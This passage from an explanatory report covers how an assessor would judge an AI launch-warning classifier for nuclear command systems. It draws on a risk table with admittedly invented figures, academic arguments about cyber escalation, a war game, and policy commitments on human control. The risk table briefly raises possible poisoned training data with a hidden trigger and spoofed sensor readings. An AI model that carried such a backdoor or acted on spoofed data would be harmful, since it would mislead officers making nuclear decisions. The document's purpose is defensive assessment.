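The assessor must now turn the findings on all five risks into one decision about the example classifier. The owner can accept it for normal use, restrict it to giving advice, keep the old program running alongside it, or reject it. A table lists the remaining doubts next to the findings so that the people who sign the decision will see them. The figures here are invented, and most come from earlier examples.

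| Risk | Finding | Remaining doubt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Two red teams found 18 flaws, and retests confirmed the repairs | About 12 more flaws probably remain | Keep the old program in parallel, on a separate computer |
| Loss of access | Alerts got through at the slowest protected rate, and the screen showed every gap in the data | Nobody can test the link against real nuclear explosions | Accept |
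| Corrupted, spoofed or poisoned information | The checks stopped altered messages, but not false readings fed to both sensors | The training data may contain a hidden trigger, and the classifier caught only 80 percent of launches of unfamiliar missiles | Restrict to advice |
| Explainability | Officers who saw only the score caught 40 percent of wrong alerts | Nobody knows how the network would behave in a mass attack | Restrict to advice |
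| Integration | A six-month trial exposed an 18-second clock error, which engineers corrected | The trial included only ten launches | Keep the old program in parallel |

Restricting the classifier to advice means officers must not report a launch on its alert alone. The doubt about nuclear explosions is no reason to reject the classifier, because the old program would lose the same data. The assessor should reject it if the developers could not say where the training examples came from, or if the classifier could delete the raw readings, because no rule about how officers use the alerts would remove those dangers.

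The final decision includes every restriction in the last column. Officers may use the classifier as advice while the old program runs beside it on a separate computer. The decision should also name the official who accepts the remaining doubts and the events that would reopen it, such as a new supplier or a missed launch.

### Why a strong result cannot offset a weak one

Adding up the scores for each risk can hide a serious weakness, because an enemy can choose where to attack. Suppose the classifier scores 10 out of 10 on four risks and 2 on false information. Its average of 8.4 looks like a comfortable pass. But if four methods of attack each succeed 1 percent of the time and a fifth succeeds 60 percent of the time, the average success rate is 12.8 percent. An enemy who knows these rates will use the fifth method and succeed 60 percent of the time, even if the developers make the other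 four impossible.

A strength can make up for a weakness only if it stops the same failure. A radar check partly makes up for poor explanations, because it can expose a false alert whatever the cause. Encryption does not, because it protects wrong scores as well as right ones. When a developer proposes that a strength offsets a weakness, the assessor should ask which failure the strength would stop and whether anyone has tested it with the other safeguards switched off.

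### Repairs that conflict

Fixing one risk can make another worse. For example, officers might want to send radar data to the classifier's computer so they can confirm its alerts faster. In the earlier crisis example, officials put the chance of an attack in the next hour at one in 1,000, and a single satellite alarm raised it to about 91 percent. An independent radar alarm would make it almost certain that an attack was coming.

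Suppose the new link would give an intruder a one in 10,000 chance of faking both alarms in a given crisis hour. Two alarms would then mean a 91 percent chance of attack, which is no higher than the chance after one alarm before the link was added. The owner could avoid this by sending the radar data over a one-way link to a separate screen that shares no computer with the classifier. Officers would then have to compare the two screens themselves, and they may not have time.

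Explanations can conflict with secrecy. If a display shows officers which readings raised a score, a spy who sees it can learn which readings to disguise. The owner can limit access to stored explanations but has to keep them, because investigators will need them after a false alert. After each repair, the owner should review every row of the table that the repair affects. A new radar link, for instance, requires new tests of intrusion, spoofing and integration.

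### Which failures matter most in a crisis

The assessor should weigh each remaining doubt by how much it would matter in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe a false alert. Political scientists disagree about which kind of digital attack would be most dangerous.

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, are most worried about successful intrusions that stay secret. A state can show an enemy its missiles without making them less effective, which helps both sides judge how damaging a war would be. But it can't reveal that it has broken into the enemy's NC3, because the enemy would then repair the weakness. The attacker therefore has an advantage its enemy doesn't know about, and the enemy relies on threats it may no longer be able to carry out.

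A secret intrusion could start a war between two rational governments. Suppose states A and B are in a dispute, and a settlement would be worth 50 to A. A has secretly broken into B's NC3. If the intrusion disables B's missiles, war is worth 90 to A. If it fails, retaliation makes war worth −950. A is 99 percent sure of success, so it values war at about 80 (0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 950) and will not settle for less. But B believes its missiles work and sees no reason to offer more than 50. A could change B's mind only by revealing the intrusion, which would destroy the advantage.

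A must be more than 96 percent sure of success before war looks better than the settlement. Such confidence is hard to justify, but an overconfident government may feel it anyway. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) listed 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and judged this one the most dangerous because clear thinking does not prevent it. He also stressed that all 21 were very unlikely.

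The usual fear is that a state that discovers an intruder will launch its weapons before it loses them. Gartzke and Lindsay find this plausible, but point out that the state might instead compromise, because it has learned that it is weaker than it thought. They also describe Canopy Wing, an alleged American Cold War program known from documents obtained by an East German intelligence officer. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders to aircraft and submarines in computer-simulated voices. The details are sketchy, but if the documents are genuine, planners were already thinking of combining jamming with spoofing.

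Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, is more worried about attacks on trust in data. She argues that a modern warning network can lose several of its many sensors without much harm, but that their data pass through a few large processing centers. An attacker who cut the power to one of these centers would probably gain little time, because it should have generators. Altering data could do more damage, because officers might believe the false data, or discover the tampering and stop trusting everything from that center. Complex algorithms add to the problem, because officers cannot easily tell which results are still sound. If forces are on high alert and local commanders have authority to launch, this confusion could lead to accidental nuclear use.

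Schneider also calls command centers the most dangerous vulnerabilities, which seems to contradict her conclusion about data. Both claims can be true if a successful attack on a command center would do the most harm but an attack on data is much more likely to succeed. She estimates neither the harm nor the likelihood, and her article is a theoretical argument without new data. She also acknowledges evidence that people have been very cautious about nuclear false alarms. In 1979 and 1980 officers doubted the false data within minutes, so distrust can lead to restraint as well as panic.

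The two arguments suggest different priorities for the classifier. If secret intrusions are the main danger, the owner should value being able to detect an intruder more than slightly reducing the number of flaws. If trust in data matters most, the third row of the table deserves the most attention, and officers need a data source they can still trust after discovering that someone has tampered with the classifier.

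### What a war game found

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a war game with 580 players between 2018 and 2020 to see how people respond to weaknesses in NC3. About 71 percent of the players were American, and 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. They formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbor invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

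The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams had an "exploit", secret access to enemy NC3 that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Others learned that the enemy had the same kind of access to their own NC3. The remaining teams had both or neither. Each team then wrote a plan and chose from 16 types of action, including diplomacy, air attack and nuclear attack.

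No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The results of the second were:

| What the team had | Teams | Attacked the enemy's NC3 | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 24 | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | A little over 30% of these teams and those with neither | None |
| Neither | 24 | See above | None |

The percentages correspond to about eight teams that used nuclear weapons, all of which had an exploit. If the exploit made no difference, chance would produce such a result only about once in 270 games. The difference between 21 and 11 percent, or about five teams and three, could easily be due to chance. The 47 teams without an exploit are too few to show that such teams never use nuclear weapons, and suggest only that fewer than about 6 percent would.

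Vulnerability alone did not make teams strike first. Many players said it made them more cautious, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. But some teams reacted by authorizing lower-level commanders to launch, or by automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on its NC3 succeeded, even without a nuclear attack. Under such orders, commanders could mistake a fault like the one that cut off 50 missiles in Wyoming in 2010 for an attack that required them to retaliate.

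The exploit seems to have made teams overconfident. Of the 43 teams that described plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on its NC3. Some teams without an exploit assumed they could carry one out anyway.

The game can show how information about an exploit changes people's plans, and players' comments help explain why, but it can't show how likely a real president is to use nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful. Each team made one move per scenario with no live opponent, so nobody had to respond to retaliation, and no lives were at risk. The exploit also blocked launches rather than corrupting data, so the game does not test Schneider's later claim that attacks on trust in data are the most dangerous.

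### The risks of leaving the system out

Rejecting the classifier would leave the old program in use, so the assessor should put that program through the same five tests. It has no training data to poison, and engineers can read its rules. But it may run on worn-out equipment, lack message authentication and take longer to recognize a launch. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in 2015 that NC3 still served its purpose, but that the risk of failure was rising as important parts aged.

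Suppose the old computer is out of service 2 percent of the time. It will miss about 2 percent of launches however good its rules are. The new computer might be out of service only 0.2 percent of the time. If the classifier also recognizes a launch 40 seconds sooner, it saves more than a fifth of the three minutes officers have for their first judgment. Waiting for a perfect test result would delay these improvements.

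*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for NTI based on interviews with 32 experts, contains the broadest claims for AI in warning systems. Interviewees thought AI could combine data from more sensors, notice patterns people miss and reduce false warnings, which would give leaders better information and more chances to calm a crisis. The study describes a range of opinions, not a consensus, and does not test these claims or give error rates.

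Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that such systems would need simulated training data. They also propose a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models vote on each warning. If three models each wrongly flag one in 1,000 harmless detections and their errors are unrelated, at least two will flag the same harmless detection about three times in a million. If one in 100 of each model's false alerts comes from an error all three share, the rate rises to about 13 in a million. Three models trained on the same simulator could easily share such an error.

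The case for modernizing is therefore strongest where the old equipment has measurable faults and the new component can run beside it. If the old program misses 2 percent of launches and the classifier misses 1 percent, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one launch in 5,000. Officers will have to handle false alerts from both programs, but no one has to choose between the two based on predicted performance.

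### Who decides and reviews in the United States

Large Pentagon programs traditionally pass through three decision points: Milestone A, before work on the riskiest technology; Milestone B, before full engineering development; and Milestone C, before production. At each one, the official in charge can approve the next stage, add conditions or stop the program. A draft of the classifier's table should be ready before Milestone B, while designers can still change the architecture cheaply, and a version with full test results should be ready before Milestone C. Programs that are mainly software can follow a separate path without these milestones, in which case the owner has to set equivalent dates.

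Other officials share responsibility. The commander of US Strategic Command has overseen the whole NC3 enterprise since 2018, and the services handle nuclear certification. With so many approvals, each official may assume that another has checked how the risks interact, so one person should sign for the whole table.

A law Congress passed in 2017 also requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess jointly, at least once a year, whether nuclear command and control could keep working through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another likely enemy. Their report goes through the Pentagon's leadership to Congress, but the public doesn't see the results. Because the law is about cyberattacks, an assessment could meet its requirements without covering whether officers understand a classifier's scores or whether the classifier's clock matches the radar's.

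Regular reviews are needed because small risks add up. If the developers deliver two updates a year and each has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault is about 10 percent after one year and 40 percent after five. Approval should therefore expire on a fixed date. Unless someone renews it, the classifier should go back to giving advice only or be taken out of service.

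### Fail-safe reviews

The United States has also reviewed its nuclear systems as a whole. In December 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a five-member committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. It had to judge whether the command system could meet both halves of the always/never requirement, delivering genuine orders in time and preventing unauthorized use. The committee recommended changes to nuclear forces and policies to reduce the danger of unauthorized launch and miscalculation.

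Most details remain secret. In 1994 the Pentagon announced that missile submarines would get coded control devices by 1997, which would make it harder for a crew to launch without authority. Outsiders don't have the committee's full report, so they can't tell how much its work contributed to that decision.

Congress ordered a second review, covering nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system, in the defense act for fiscal year 2022. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review endorsed the idea. The Pentagon has not published detailed findings, so the public cannot tell whether the reviewers examined machine learning or what changed as a result.

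In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for independent, periodic and comprehensive reviews in every nuclear-armed state that would cover AI and look for ways to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The article argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI weakens, such as that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also warns that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

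A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert, access to classified systems, and enough independence to report bad news. Too little is public about earlier reviews to show how much they reduced the danger. But a review of the whole enterprise could find problems that a test of the classifier alone would miss, such as several warning programs trained on the same faulty simulator. Reviewers could publish how many recommendations they had made and how many the Pentagon had carried out without revealing any weaknesses.

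### What promises of human control leave out

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment in 2022, to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The 2022 commitment could apply to the classifier, which informs a decision but doesn't make one. The US-Chinese statement does not clearly apply to it.

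In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The statement mentions how weapons function, how crews validate orders and the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States voted against it.

These commitments are useful because they oppose systems that could launch weapons on their own. But a human decision can satisfy the US-Chinese statement and still go wrong through any of NTI's five risks:

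- An intruder may have changed the software that prepares the warning.
- Jamming may stop the warning from arriving, or the order from leaving.
- The warning may be false.
- Nobody may be able to explain why the system raised it.
- Two sensors may disagree because their clocks do.

The American policy statement comes closest to covering some of these, since checking orders guards against forgery, but it sets no standard for the data on which a president bases an order. Interviewees in the study by Shaw and colleagues feared "good decisions based on bad information". They also worried that a polished briefing written by AI could make a president think that experienced people had already judged its contents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that human control may mean little if AI leaves so little time for a decision that people have to rely on it to keep up.

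A more useful commitment would specify what the human must be able to do. Officers using the classifier should be able to see the raw readings, consult a sensor that does not share the classifier's data path, and reject an alert without anyone's permission. An assessor can test all three in a drill.

### What is known about other countries

Far less is public about how other nuclear-armed states test their systems. Britain and France joined the 2022 commitment, and China joined the United States in the 2024 Lima statement, but neither text describes how a government checks a component. Russia had made no matching pledge by then. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to help pass on a launch order if an attack destroyed the leadership. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders do not know how much of it is automatic.

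The structure of a state's forces affects which failures matter most. Schneider warns that a state with few ways of delivering nuclear weapons is more exposed to a single cyberattack. She says Britain and France each rely on submarines and aircraft. However, Britain has used only submarines for its own nuclear weapons since 1998, so a fault common to all its submarines would be especially serious.

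Lindsay thinks the most dangerous rivalry is between a state with a small arsenal and weak digital defenses and a stronger state skilled at cyber operations, such as North Korea and the United States. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons if its leaders judge that an attack on important strategic targets is coming. The law also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangers the command system. It is unclear whether "automatic" refers to a machine or to standing orders, but in either case officials could mistake a failed communications link for the start of such an attack.

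India, Pakistan and Israel have published very little about the digital security of their nuclear forces. They may still run tests, since the United States also keeps most of its results secret. But without even an outline of how these states review their systems, a neighbor that detects a strange alert has little basis for judging whether a fault caused it.
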